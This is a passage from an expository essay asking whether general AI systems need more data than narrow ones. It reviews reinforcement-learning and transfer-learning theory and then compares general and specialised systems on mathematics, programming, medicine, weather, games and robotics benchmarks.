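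These formulas offer some support for the idea that an agent can be competent at one task without a full model of its environment. The cart's complete table of transition probabilities has HS²A entries. When S is much larger than H³/ε², which is 800,000 here, an agent that learns one task takes fewer steps in total than the table has entries, so it can act almost optimally without an accurate copy of the table. The theorem that general agents contain world models is about agents that can pursue many goals, not just one.

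### A list of tasks is much cheaper

Few people need a system that can pursue every conceivable reward. Jin and colleagues left open whether an agent could avoid the S² if it had to prepare only for rewards fixed in advance. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) showed that it could. Their algorithm needs on the order of H⁵SA·log N/ε² episodes to prepare for N tasks, a number that grows with S instead of S².

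While exploring, the agent gives itself a bonus for each action, and the bonus shrinks every time it repeats that action in the same state at the same step. The bonuses lead it to states and actions on which it has little data. Afterwards, it receives sample rewards for each task and uses the data it collected to learn a policy.

A reward can badly mislead the cart only if it happens to match the random errors in the cart's records. A reward fixed before the exploration can match them only by chance. With N such rewards there are N chances of a match, and the cart can offset them with a number of extra episodes that grows with log N. For the same reason, the previous section's rule checker could handle a million rules with little extra data.

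The logarithm grows very slowly. The list would need about e^S tasks for log N to reach S and bring back the S². For 100,000 states, e^S has more than 43,000 digits.

Ridel and Cohen's 2026 result for lists looks better still, but it has a catch. Their algorithm needs on the order of

H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε

episodes when the length of the list is at most polynomial in S, A and H. The first term equals the cost of a single known reward. The second is the cost of working out how to explore, and it contains S². It is the larger of the two unless ε is below about 1/(SH), which here is 0.0000005 points out of 20.

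| Problem | Guarantee | Episodes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One known reward | H³SA/ε² | 8×10¹¹ |
| Fixed list (Zhang, Ma and Singla) | H⁵SA·log N/ε² | 3×10¹⁴, times log N |
| Fixed list (Ridel and Cohen) | H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε | 1.6×10¹⁷ |
| Any reward | H³S²A/ε² | 8×10¹⁶ |

At this accuracy, the newer guarantee for a list is worse than the guarantee for any reward, and the older guarantee for a list is much better than both. Ridel and Cohen still improved substantially on the previous best result of this form, whose second term was H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, or about 6×10³² episodes. These guarantees are upper limits on what particular algorithms need, and nobody has shown that a list must take anywhere near this many more episodes than a single task. In the example, the number of episodes actually needed for a list of moderate length is somewhere between the figures in the first two rows.

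The result for lists weakens the case for narrow systems. A system that could do a million distinct tasks would surely count as general. The factor of S compares learning one task with preparing for every mathematically possible task, and no real system has to prepare for all of those.

Separate narrow systems can use more data in total than a shared one. If each of N systems explores the building for itself, together they need N times the data for one task. By these formulas, ignoring logarithms, this exceeds the data needed for Zhang, Ma and Singla's shared exploration once there are more than H² tasks, or 400 in the example. With more than S tasks, it also exceeds the data needed to prepare for any reward. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes reward-free exploration similarly, as upfront work that developers can spread over many tasks. The comparison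 assumes that all the tasks take place in the same environment, since a cart and a chess engine, for example, would have no exploration to share.

What the agent learns along the way also matters for safety. Zhang, Ma and Singla proved that their algorithm keeps visiting every state it can reach and trying every action there, and that its records are good enough to estimate the transition probabilities. An agent with three tasks on its list would collect nearly the same records as one with a thousand. The same paper points out that an agent exploring for one known reward may leave irrelevant regions largely unexplored, but it isn't guaranteed to. As with the hospital's stored records, limiting what the agent can explore limits its knowledge more reliably than shortening the list of tasks.

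### An exponential gap, and how it closes

A factor of S is impractically large if every camera image counts as a separate state. Researchers therefore study agents that generalise from one state to another. In the simplest version, the agent receives d numerical features of each state and action, such as distances and speeds, and some important quantity is a weighted sum of these features.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, found that knowing the reward can give an exponential advantage in deterministic systems, where an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. They assumed that the optimal value function is linear. This function gives the total reward an agent can still earn if it takes a certain action now and acts optimally afterwards.

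With one known reward, this problem is easy. Wen and Van Roy published an algorithm in 2013 that solves it in a number of episodes polynomial in d and H. Roughly, each time the agent earns less than it predicted, it learns something new about the weights, and there are only d weights for each step.

Without a reward, the agent can't check its predictions. Wang and colleagues' hard case resembles a building where every corridor forks. Almost all routes lead to the same dead end, but one leads to a room with two doors, only one of which leads to the parcel. The agent explores without knowing which route matters. It may be able to work out the route once it receives the reward, but it can't tell from the reward which door is correct, so if it never found the room, it has to guess.

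The number of routes doubles with every step. Wang and colleagues proved that an agent that explores for at most 2^H/100 episodes has at most a 0.6 probability of finding a nearly optimal policy. For H = 50, that limit is about 11 trillion episodes. The number of states also grows exponentially with H in this example, so the result is consistent with the formulas for small environments. The linear value function lets an agent avoid visiting every state only if it knows the reward.

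A simulator removes the difficulty if it lets the agent query the result of any action in any state without first having to reach that state. Wang and colleagues showed that dH queries are then enough. For each step, the agent picks d state-action pairs whose features can be mixed to produce the features of all the others, and queries where each pair leads. Once it knows the reward, it works backwards from the last step, calculating the values of the d pairs and mixing them to get the rest. The agent therefore needed exponential exploration only to reach informative states, and a developer with a good simulator can avoid it.

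The gap also closes if the dynamics themselves are linear, meaning that each transition probability is a weighted sum of the features. The agent can then use what it learns in one state to predict where actions lead in others. Under this assumption, Wang and colleagues needed on the order of d³H⁶/ε² episodes to prepare for any reward that is linear in the features, regardless of the number of states. Wagenmaker and colleagues reduced this to d²H⁵/ε².

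They also proved that even one known reward can require on the order of d²H²/ε² episodes, so in the worst case knowing the reward saves no episodes, apart from the powers of H. Knowing the reward can still save a factor of S in small environments because, although these can be treated as linear environments with d = SA, they are particularly easy ones for an agent that knows its reward.

### From tables to neural networks

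The formulas with S apply to tabular environments, in which the agent treats each state as unrelated to every other. Wagenmaker and colleagues call this setting "quite limited in practice", because real environments may have infinitely many states and similar states often behave similarly. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible values. With that many states, even the formula for one reward would require an impossible number of episodes. Yet neural networks learn to act from images, so they must be exploiting regularities that the tabular theory leaves out.

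The gap between learning one task and preparing for any task disappears when the dynamics are linear, but becomes exponential when only the value function is. A large neural network need not satisfy either assumption, so it is hard to say how large the gap is in that case. Steier warns that the guarantees for linear environments can give "misleading confidence" when people apply them to arbitrary features from a deep network. He recommends fitting value functions to data from a random policy and checking whether the errors on fresh data grow with the horizon. If they do, the linear assumption is wrong. He also lists useful guarantees for very large function classes as an open problem, because the existing ones depend on conditions that developers can rarely check.

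The results are also worst-case. A real building is unlikely to have thousands of halls whose exits differ only by tiny probabilities, or a single informative room at the end of one route among trillions. When the best action is clearly better than the alternatives, an agent may need far less data than these formulas imply, whether or not it knows its reward. Ridel and Cohen left experiments and non-tabular environments to future work, so we cannot infer from their matching limits how large the gap is for the networks that companies train.

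I would therefore be wrong to treat the factor of 100,000 in the example as a forecast for modern AI.

In the theory, every agent starts out knowing nothing, but many developers now start with a model already trained on a large body of text, images or recorded behaviour. That model has already done much of the learning that broad knowledge requires, so the practical comparison for these developers is between adapting it and training a narrow model from scratch.

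## When does learning more than the task make the task easier?

Vapnik advised people with little data not to solve a more general problem as a step toward a specific one. Developers who adapt a broadly trained model do roughly the opposite, and several formal results explain why that can work. Learning more than the task can require much less data when many tasks depend on the same features, or when an environment's rules are simpler than the best way to act in it. But the extra learning in these results is closely related to the task, so the results support somewhat broader systems more than very general ones.

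### Features that many tasks share

Suppose the hospital records 10,000 measurements for each patient and wants to predict how severe a newly described disease will be. If severity is a weighted sum of the measurements plus some noise, a system that learns from that disease alone must estimate 10,000 weights. Now suppose the severity of every disease depends on the measurements only through ten underlying quantities, such as inflammation or kidney function, each of which is a weighted sum of the measurements. A system that could already compute those ten quantities would have only ten weights left to estimate.

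Researchers call such shared quantities features, and a set of them a representation. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, calculated how much data a representation saves when the system has to learn it first. Their method fits T source tasks together, with n examples of each, and forces all of them to use the same k features. It then keeps those features fixed and uses m examples of the new task to fit the last k weights. The average squared error, beyond what noise makes unavoidable, is on the order of

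dk/(nT) + k/m,

where d is the number of measurements. Learning the new task alone gives an error of about d/m.

The first term is the error from learning the features. There are k features with d weights each, and all nT source examples help to estimate those dk weights. The second term is the error from learning the new task once the features are known. With d = 10,000, k = 10 and T = 1,000, and ignoring constants, keeping each term to 0.01 requires ten million source examples and 1,000 patients with the new disease. Without the shared features, the hospital would need a million patients with that disease, and a rare disease may never have that many.

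The example is at the edge of what the theorem covers, because n must be well above d, and here both are 10,000. The source tasks must also be diverse, together using all ten features to a similar extent. If no source disease involves the kidneys, the data contain no information about how to compute kidney function, however many patients the hospital adds (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020, *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*). The same paper shows that pooling can recover the features even when no single source task has enough examples to be learned on its own. That guarantee has dk² in place of dk, so it requires ten times as many source examples here.

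The saving also applies to the source tasks themselves. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (first published in 2000), imagined a learner in an "environment" of related tasks, such as telling each handwritten character from all the others. He proved that when it learns T tasks together, the number of examples it needs for each is on the order of

a + b/T,

where a is the number it would need if it already knew the right features, and b measures how complex the possible sets of features are. With the hospital's numbers, a is 1,000 and b is ten million, so a thousand diseases learned together need about 11,000 patients each, or 11 million in total. A thousand separate narrow systems would need a billion. Baxter also described an experiment in which a system learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 characters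 it had never seen.

How many source tasks a developer needs depends on what the developer assumes about them. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, assumed only that the old and new tasks are random draws from the same population of tasks. The error from learning the features then falls as 1/√T, where T is the number of source tasks, and extra examples of the same tasks don't reduce it. If one example revealed everything about a task, for instance, more examples would add nothing, and only more tasks could show what the population is like. For a yes-or-no version of the hospital's problem, they suggest using far more than k²d tasks, which here is a million. The theorem of Du and colleagues requires only 2k tasks, or 20, because it assumes that those tasks cover every feature the new one will use. A developer can rarely confirm that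 before trying the new task.

Real networks compute more complicated features than weighted sums. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extended the analysis to general features, including those of deep networks, and summarised the diversity of the source tasks in a single number, ν. The part of the error that comes from imperfect features is divided by ν and shrinks only with the square root of the amount of source data, so halving the diversity quadruples the source data needed. Their standard example of success is an image network that developers train on a large general collection of photographs and then adapt by retraining only its last layers. Researchers are only beginning to explain why a few examples can be enough to adapt even very large models, according to *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026).

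### A skill that networks learned only with its parts

In the hospital example, narrow training works but takes more data. Michaud and colleagues found a case where it failed outright. Their task used parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd or even number of ones. Each input had 64 ordinary bits and four switches. Each switch had its own fixed set of four bits, and the network had to give the parity of all the bits whose switches were on. It had to learn from examples which bits belonged to which switch. In the target task, all four switches were on, so the answer was the parity of 16 bits.

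In one experiment, 40 small networks trained on an equal mix of the target task and its four component tasks, each with only one switch on. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the target task, most in fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the target task alone learned it within two billion examples. The mixed training worked better even though only a fifth of its examples came from the target task.

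Parity is hard for networks to learn because finding most of the correct bits doesn't improve accuracy. A rule that uses 15 of the correct 16 bits is right half the time, no better than guessing, so training can't approach the answer gradually. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has already learned the four four-bit parities in its first layer only has to find the parity of those four results in its second.

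That explanation may be incomplete. Networks with a single hidden layer have no second layer in which to combine the results. They did learn more slowly, but 19 of 40 still succeeded with the mixed training.

The target examples alone contained more than enough information. The formula for the apples, applied to every possible choice of 16 bits, gives 3,682 examples for a 1% error and a 5% failure probability. A program that treats the problem as algebra would need fewer than 100. The component tasks helped because of how people train neural networks, and a different learning method would not have needed them. The experiment is therefore consistent with the claim that a narrow task can take little data, but it shows that the usual training method may be unable to use that data.

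Michaud and colleagues called their task "fairly contrived" and were unsure whether real tasks show similarly strong effects. They noted that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. But they suggested that such effects may partly explain why large general models are so good at many narrow tasks, which is one reason they then tried cutting narrow networks out of broad ones. However, the extra training tasks in the parity experiment were all parts of the target task. A developer who knew those parts could train a system on them and still end up with one that can only compute parity.

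### Modelling the data with fewer examples

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, tested Vapnik's maxim on a problem from his own field, sorting items into two categories. In a spam filter, for example, logistic regression, a discriminative method, directly learns a weight for each word and adds the weights up. Naive Bayes, a generative method, first estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in genuine email, then works out which category is more likely to have produced the message. It solves the more general problem first, since its estimates describe the emails as well as the boundary between the two categories. Both methods produce a flat boundary.

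With unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate as naive Bayes, because it finds the best flat boundary. But with n words, logistic regression can need on the order of n examples to get close to the accuracy it would reach with unlimited data, while naive Bayes can get close to its own limit with on the order of log n.

The difference arises because naive Bayes estimates each frequency by counting, and every count uses the same emails. For a vocabulary of 1,000 words, 565 emails of each kind are enough to estimate all 2,000 frequencies to within 0.1, with 95% probability. For a million words, 910 of each kind are enough. The number of emails needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of words, just as the number of stored examples needed to check a fixed list of rules grew only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

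Accurate frequencies lead to accurate sorting only if many of the words carry some evidence, so that the total for a typical email is well away from the borderline. Naive Bayes also assumes that words occur independently within each category. If "bank" and "account" nearly always appear together, it counts the same evidence twice, and more data won't correct the mistake. This is why its final error is often higher.

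Ng and Jordan compared the two methods on 15 public datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each into training and test data. The results largely matched the theory. Naive Bayes tended to do better with little training data, and logistic regression usually caught up with or overtook it as the training set grew. In a few cases, mostly where the dataset was small, logistic regression never caught up.

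Vapnik meant his advice for people with little data, but that is when the more general method did better here. His own example still supports the advice, because it involved a full table of how the measurements vary together. Ng and Jordan pointed out that such a table is unusable when there are fewer examples than measurements, so a method that needs it can't learn much faster than logistic regression. Naive Bayes avoids the table by assuming the measurements are independent within each class. This assumption makes its description of the data very crude, but lets it learn from fewer examples. How much data a system needs therefore depends more on the strength of its assumptions than on how much it models.

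### Learning how an environment works

An agent faces a similar choice. A model-based method learns how the environment responds to actions and then plans. A model-free method learns a policy directly, or learns how much reward each action will eventually bring. Vapnik's maxim seems to favour model-free methods, since a model of the environment can also be used to plan for other rewards. The factor of S between learning one task and preparing for any task also seems to favour them. But that factor comes from environments in which the states are all unrelated, and many environments have a simpler structure.

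A factory with 20 machines, each in one of four conditions, has over a trillion possible states. Suppose each machine's next condition depends only on the chosen action and the current condition of one machine, which may be a neighbour. A complete model for two actions and 20 steps then needs only 12,800 numbers, even if the probabilities change at every step. Without this structure, it could need about 3.5 quadrillion.

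*Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) proves that in some environments of this kind, a model-based method needs exponentially fewer trial runs than model-free methods do. The number it needs is polynomial in the horizon H, which is the number of steps in a run. If a model-free method uses far fewer than 2^H runs, then in at least one environment in the family it has at least a one-in-three chance of producing a policy that falls short of the best by half the maximum reward. For 50 steps, 2^H is about a quadrillion runs.

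The proof depends on how Sun and colleagues define a model-free method. Under their definition, the method gets information about each state only through the scores that its candidate policies or value functions assign to it. These scores can hide which machine is in which condition, so the method can't use that information to learn. A richer set of candidates may reveal it and avoid the limit. The model-based method also starts with more information, because its set of possible models must contain the true one. In the factory, this means knowing in advance which machine affects which. Sun and colleagues acknowledged both points, and added that the two kinds of method need almost the same amount of data in tabular environments.

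*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) compares the complexity of a model of the environment with that of the best policy, regardless of the amount of data. In its simplest example, a state is a number between 0 and 1 written in binary. At every step, the digits move one place left and the first one drops off. The agent earns a point whenever the first digit is 1. It can let the digits move unchanged, or give up a small part of its score to flip a digit about H places along, which will reach the front much later.

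Each action's effect on the state can be drawn with at most three straight lines. The best policy flips the distant digit whenever it would otherwise be 0. That digit switches between 0 and 1 so often as the state increases that the policy has 2^(H+1) separate pieces, or about two million for H = 20. Dong and colleagues proved that even a policy earning 92% of the best possible reward needs exponentially many pieces, so a network with a fixed number of layers would have to be exponentially wide to represent such a policy. An agent that has learned the simple dynamics can plan instead, and each extra step of planning doubles the number of pieces its behaviour can have.

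The policy is complicated only for networks of this kind. A program that can read binary digits could implement it in one line of code, and networks with more layers can represent far more pieces. Still, Dong and colleagues found complicated value functions in a sizable fraction of randomly generated environments, and adding a planner to existing agents improved their performance on standard simulated-robot tasks. Chess is a more familiar example. Its rules fit on a page, but nobody can write down the best move in every position.

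The same paper notes that the opposite can also happen, when parts of an environment are extremely hard to predict and have no effect on the reward. A good model for a task covers only what affects the reward. The delivery cart's camera might show crowds of visitors, for example, and modelling their clothes would waste data.

Learning to predict can help an agent even before it plans, because it shapes the features the agent learns. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained on many simulated control tasks with an added prediction objective formed more varied features, which separated the tasks more clearly. Without that objective, the features collapsed into a much smaller range.

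### The no-free-lunch argument

Some people defend specialised learners with the "no free lunch" theorems. In the best known of these, published in 1996, David Wolpert proved that every learner's accuracy on examples it has not seen is exactly 50% when averaged over every possible way of labelling the data with two labels.

The apple example illustrates the proof. Suppose the grower has labelled 99 of 100 apples. For every complete labelling that makes the last apple large, another agrees on the first 99 and makes the last one small. Any prediction for the last apple matches only one of the two, so if both count equally, its average accuracy is 50%.

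Neither a general nor a specialised learner can beat guessing under these conditions. A system can learn only if it makes assumptions that fit its data. The theorem would support specialised learners only if different tasks needed very different assumptions.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argued that a single assumption, that the answer is simple, suits most real tasks. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Labellings with no pattern dominate Wolpert's average. A random string of labels has less than one chance in 10^29 of being compressible by even 100 bits. Goldblum and colleagues showed that real labels, by contrast, compress well, using trained networks to compress them.

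In one experiment, researchers took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, and turned each row into an image in which each pixel stood for one column. They then trained small image-recognition networks on these images. The networks performed well, even though they are designed for pictures, where neighbouring pixels are related, and neighbouring columns of a table need not be. A guaranteed upper limit on their error, based only on the simplicity of what they had learned, was close to their actual error. This suggests that a preference for simple answers explains most of their success.

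A learner with this preference can keep many possibilities open with little extra data. The formula for the apples counts all rules equally, so a bigger class always needs more data. Suppose instead that the learner divides one unit of trust among the rules and chooses the most trusted rule that fits the labels. If the correct rule has a share P, then ln(1/P) replaces ln |H| in the formula. Suppose the learner gives half its trust to the 100 cut-off rules and spreads the other half over all 2^100 possible labellings. If a cut-off rule is correct, 199 apples are enough, compared with 185 for a learner that considers only cut-off rules. If no cut-off rule is correct, the flexible learner can still succeed with 1,493 apples, while the specialised one will fail however many apples it sees.

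Goldblum and colleagues found something similar with image classifiers. A small network did well on small datasets and poorly on a large one, while a bigger network did the reverse. A combination that favoured the small network unless the data supported using the bigger one did well on all of them.

These results answer the no-free-lunch argument, but they are about learning methods rather than the systems they produce. A general-purpose method that learns only from chess games still produces a narrow system, so one can accept everything in the paper and still prefer a separate system for each task. The paper also doesn't show that one existing method can learn everything. It notes that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, fail on some simple problems with recursive structure.

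### Which tasks benefit from broader learning?

The hospital needed far fewer patients because ten features could replace 10,000 measurements. If the diseases depended on 5,000 features, learning the new disease would still take 500,000 patients, and learning the features would take five billion source examples. Maurer and colleagues concluded that if the original data have about as few dimensions as the shared features, learning tasks together "isn't worth the extra computational labour".

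Whether learning tasks together saves data also depends on how many tasks there are. In the original example, learning the features takes ten million examples, as many as learning ten diseases from scratch. By the formulas, learning the diseases together begins to save data overall at the eleventh. A hospital that cares about only one disease would do better to study it alone, if it could find enough patients. A developer who downloads a trained model avoids this calculation because another organisation has already learned the features.

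Source examples can also be much cheaper than examples of the task itself. Maurer and colleagues describe a 2005 method by Ando and Zhang that creates artificial tasks from unlabelled data by hiding part of each record and predicting it. Language models learn from text in much the same way, so nobody has to label the text. If a specialist charges $10 to assess one patient, reducing the number of patients from a million to 1,000 saves nearly $10 million, and the ten million source examples that make this possible are free. The saving is much smaller when labels for the task itself are already cheap, as in chess, where a program can generate them by playing against itself.

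It is harder to say how often a difficult skill depends on easier ones the way parity did. If developers know the component skills, they can teach those and keep the system narrow. Otherwise, a broad mixture of data is more likely than a narrow one to include those skills by accident.

The same uncertainty applies to shared features. In the theory, useful source tasks are related to the target task, such as diagnosing other diseases with the same underlying causes. Nothing in these results suggests that a diagnostic system benefits from training on Roman history. But a developer often can't tell in advance which tasks share structure with the target, so starting from the broadest model available is an easy way to cover the possibilities, even if the system never uses most of what that model has learned.

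## Do general systems beat specialised ones in practice, and does the market favour them?

General systems now beat specialised ones at much of the work people do in words, symbols and code. Specialised systems still lead in board games, weather forecasting and protein structure, and they usually cost far less to run. However, almost none of these comparisons used equal computing power for both systems, so the results are a better guide to what a buyer can get today than to whether generality itself helps.

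### Mathematics and programming

Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 worked on the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

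A year later, general models from DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points on the 2025 problems, enough for gold. They read the problems in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limit. However, the problems were different from the previous year's, and neither company published how much computing it had used. The distinction between specialised and general is also unclear here, because AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model, and DeepMind gave its general model, Gemini, a selection of worked solutions and some hints about olympiad problems.

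General models have since moved on to research proofs, which they also often write in Lean. They have taken over the work of specialised provers but still rely on Lean, a specialised checker, to verify the proofs.

Programming contests offer a better-documented comparison. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) followed one general model, o1, through several rounds of specialisation, then compared the result with o1's general successor, o3. The models' ratings come from simulated contests on Codeforces, a competition website, and work much like chess ratings.

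| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1 with extra training on coding | 1807 |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full hand-designed selection method | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points. Extra training added 134 of those points, and the rest came from better ways of choosing which of many candidate programs to submit. For each part of a problem, the specialised version, o1-ioi, wrote up to 10,000 programs, ran them on test inputs it had generated, grouped those that gave identical outputs, and ranked the groups.

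OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. When OpenAI later raised the limit from 50 submissions per problem to 10,000, the score rose to 362, just above the gold threshold. The system could already write good enough programs, but it was bad at picking them out. On the same problems, o3 scored 396 with 50 submissions chosen from 1,024 programs per problem. Nobody had designed a selection method for o3 beyond taking the programs it had spent longest on. It had learned to check its own work, and when a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple and compared the two outputs.

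This is a striking result for general training, but *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* notes that o3 also had significantly more training compute (total computation) than o1. A fairer test would give o3 the same extra coding practice and selection method as o1-ioi and check whether specialisation still helped.

### Medicine and finance

As in mathematics, a general model beat a specialised one on medical exam questions. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model fine-tuned for medicine, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, reached 90.2% with GPT-4 without further training. They showed it similar questions with worked answers, asked it to reason step by step, and took a vote over several attempts. The voting used extra compute on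 every question, and the worked answers gave GPT-4 some specialised help because they were medical data.

Exams are a poor guide to clinical use, and some of the best clinical evidence concerns narrow systems. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 on a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, in which radiologists using a specialised AI system to read mammograms found 29% more cancers than those using standard double reading, with 44% fewer readings. The trial did not test a general model, so it is evidence that a narrow system can do this job well, but not that a general one would do worse.

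Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, on text that was about half financial. It correctly answered 43% of the questions in ConvFinQA, a test of multi-step arithmetic on company reports. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 correctly answered 76% without being given any examples. But GPT-4 did worse than small purpose-built models at picking out the names of people and companies in financial contracts. One would expect specialised models to keep their advantage longest on clerical tasks like this, which have a fixed format.

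### Proteins, weather, board games and puzzles

Goldfeder and colleagues' favourite example, after chess, is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed and trained specifically to predict protein structures. Its 2021 version set a new standard of accuracy, and a chatbot can predict a protein's structure more accurately by running such a program than by guessing the coordinates.

Weather forecasting is similar. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) presented GraphCast, a network with 37 million parameters, which is tiny compared with language models. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on 90% of the 1,380 quantities tested, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip.

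Broader training has helped within this field, though. Microsoft's Aurora, which Bodnar and colleagues described in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2025), learned from more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data. Its developers then adapted it to forecast ordinary weather, air pollution, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical cyclones. Aurora is much more general than GraphCast, but it didn't need to learn unrelated subjects such as history. This fits the formal results on shared features, in which the extra tasks that help are related to the target.

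Specialised programs have been far better at chess than general language models. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match with Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine of the time. OpenAI's o3 won a public knockout tournament for general language models in August 2025, and Magnus Carlsen estimated its strength at about 1200, the level of a casual club player. Newer models may play much better, but a free engine on a phone already plays far better than any human. In Go, a more general learning method beat a more specialised one. A version of AlphaZero trained on Go beat its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had built for Go alone, although the player that the more general method produced was just as narrow.

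Small networks can also do well on puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about seven million parameters and improves its answer by running the same small network over it repeatedly. After training on 1,000 very hard Sudokus, it solved 87% of the test puzzles, while the language models in the comparison solved none. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of inferring visual rules from a few examples, it scored 8%, against about 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model many thousands of times its size.

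Some general models were already ahead of the tiny model on ARC-AGI-2, such as xAI's Grok 4 with about 16%, and its lead over Google's models lasted only about six weeks. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45%, at roughly $77 per puzzle compared with about $2 for the tiny model. The tiny model also trains on the example grids of the puzzles it has to solve, so a new puzzle requires more training. A language model that can run code doesn't need to solve Sudoku puzzles itself, because a short conventional program can solve them all.

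### Robots

General systems have only recently become serious contenders in robotics. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models that controlled a simulated humanoid by writing code. Each model had five practice episodes per task, kept only its notes and code, and was then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Performance varied greatly by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, and Astra was perfect on the toy piano, the abacus and an assembly task at a conveyor belt. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no robot finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

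That same month, DeepMind announced a new vision-language-action model, a type of network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable model of this type. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid running DeepMind's models picked metal brackets out of loose bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that it succeeded 96% of the time, but DeepMind did not disclose how many trials it ran, how long they took or how fast the line was moving.

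The 61% and 96% figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers ten different tasks in a simulator, after a few minutes' practice in other rooms, while the second covers one repeated task in a real factory. 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that the head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said a few weeks of further training had improved performance markedly. The Mercedes system is also not strictly narrow. DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks, from tying bows to transferring liquids, and a second model kept track of the workflow while the first moved the arms and hands.

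Rankings on shared tests are more informative. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combined many robot benchmarks into one index and found language models in first and second place, ahead of every dedicated robot-control design. However, the language models are slow and expensive. On the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the top language model fully completes one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in model fees.

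Progress has also been fast. The robotics company XDOF runs a test of 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot or spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

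### Why does the general system win when it wins?

A general system can outperform a specialised one for at least four reasons, only some of which have to do with generality. It may have had more compute, seen broader data that happened to include the task, improved at the task by practising different ones (transfer in the proper sense), or used specialised tools. GPT-4's medical score, for example, could be due largely to the medical textbooks in its training data and not at all to its practice at writing poetry.

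To tell these apart, one would want to hold compute equal, and hardly anyone does.

| Comparison | Stronger side | Compute equal? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and general models, olympiad problems | General | Unpublished |
| o1-ioi and o3, programming | General | No, o3 had more training |
| Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4, medical exam | General | Unpublished |
| BloombergGPT and GPT-4, financial questions | General | Unpublished |
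| Chess engines and language models | Specialised | No |
| Tiny Recursive Model and Deep Think, ARC-AGI-2 | General | No, the general model used vastly more |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 and language models | No common test | No |

In the cases where the general system won and something is known about compute, the general system had more. The wins are still real. Extra compute is a normal consequence of generality, because companies will spend far more on a model they can sell to everyone than on one for a single trade. But the same money spent on a specialised system might have bought better performance.

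Two older experiments come closer to a fair test because they keep the network the same size. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau and colleagues (2020) trained language networks on 7 to 100 languages. Going from 7 to 15 improved results, especially for languages with little text, which is a clear sign that learning transferred between languages. Beyond that, results got worse because more languages had to share the same network capacity. Average accuracy on a comprehension test was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. A larger network recovered some of the loss.

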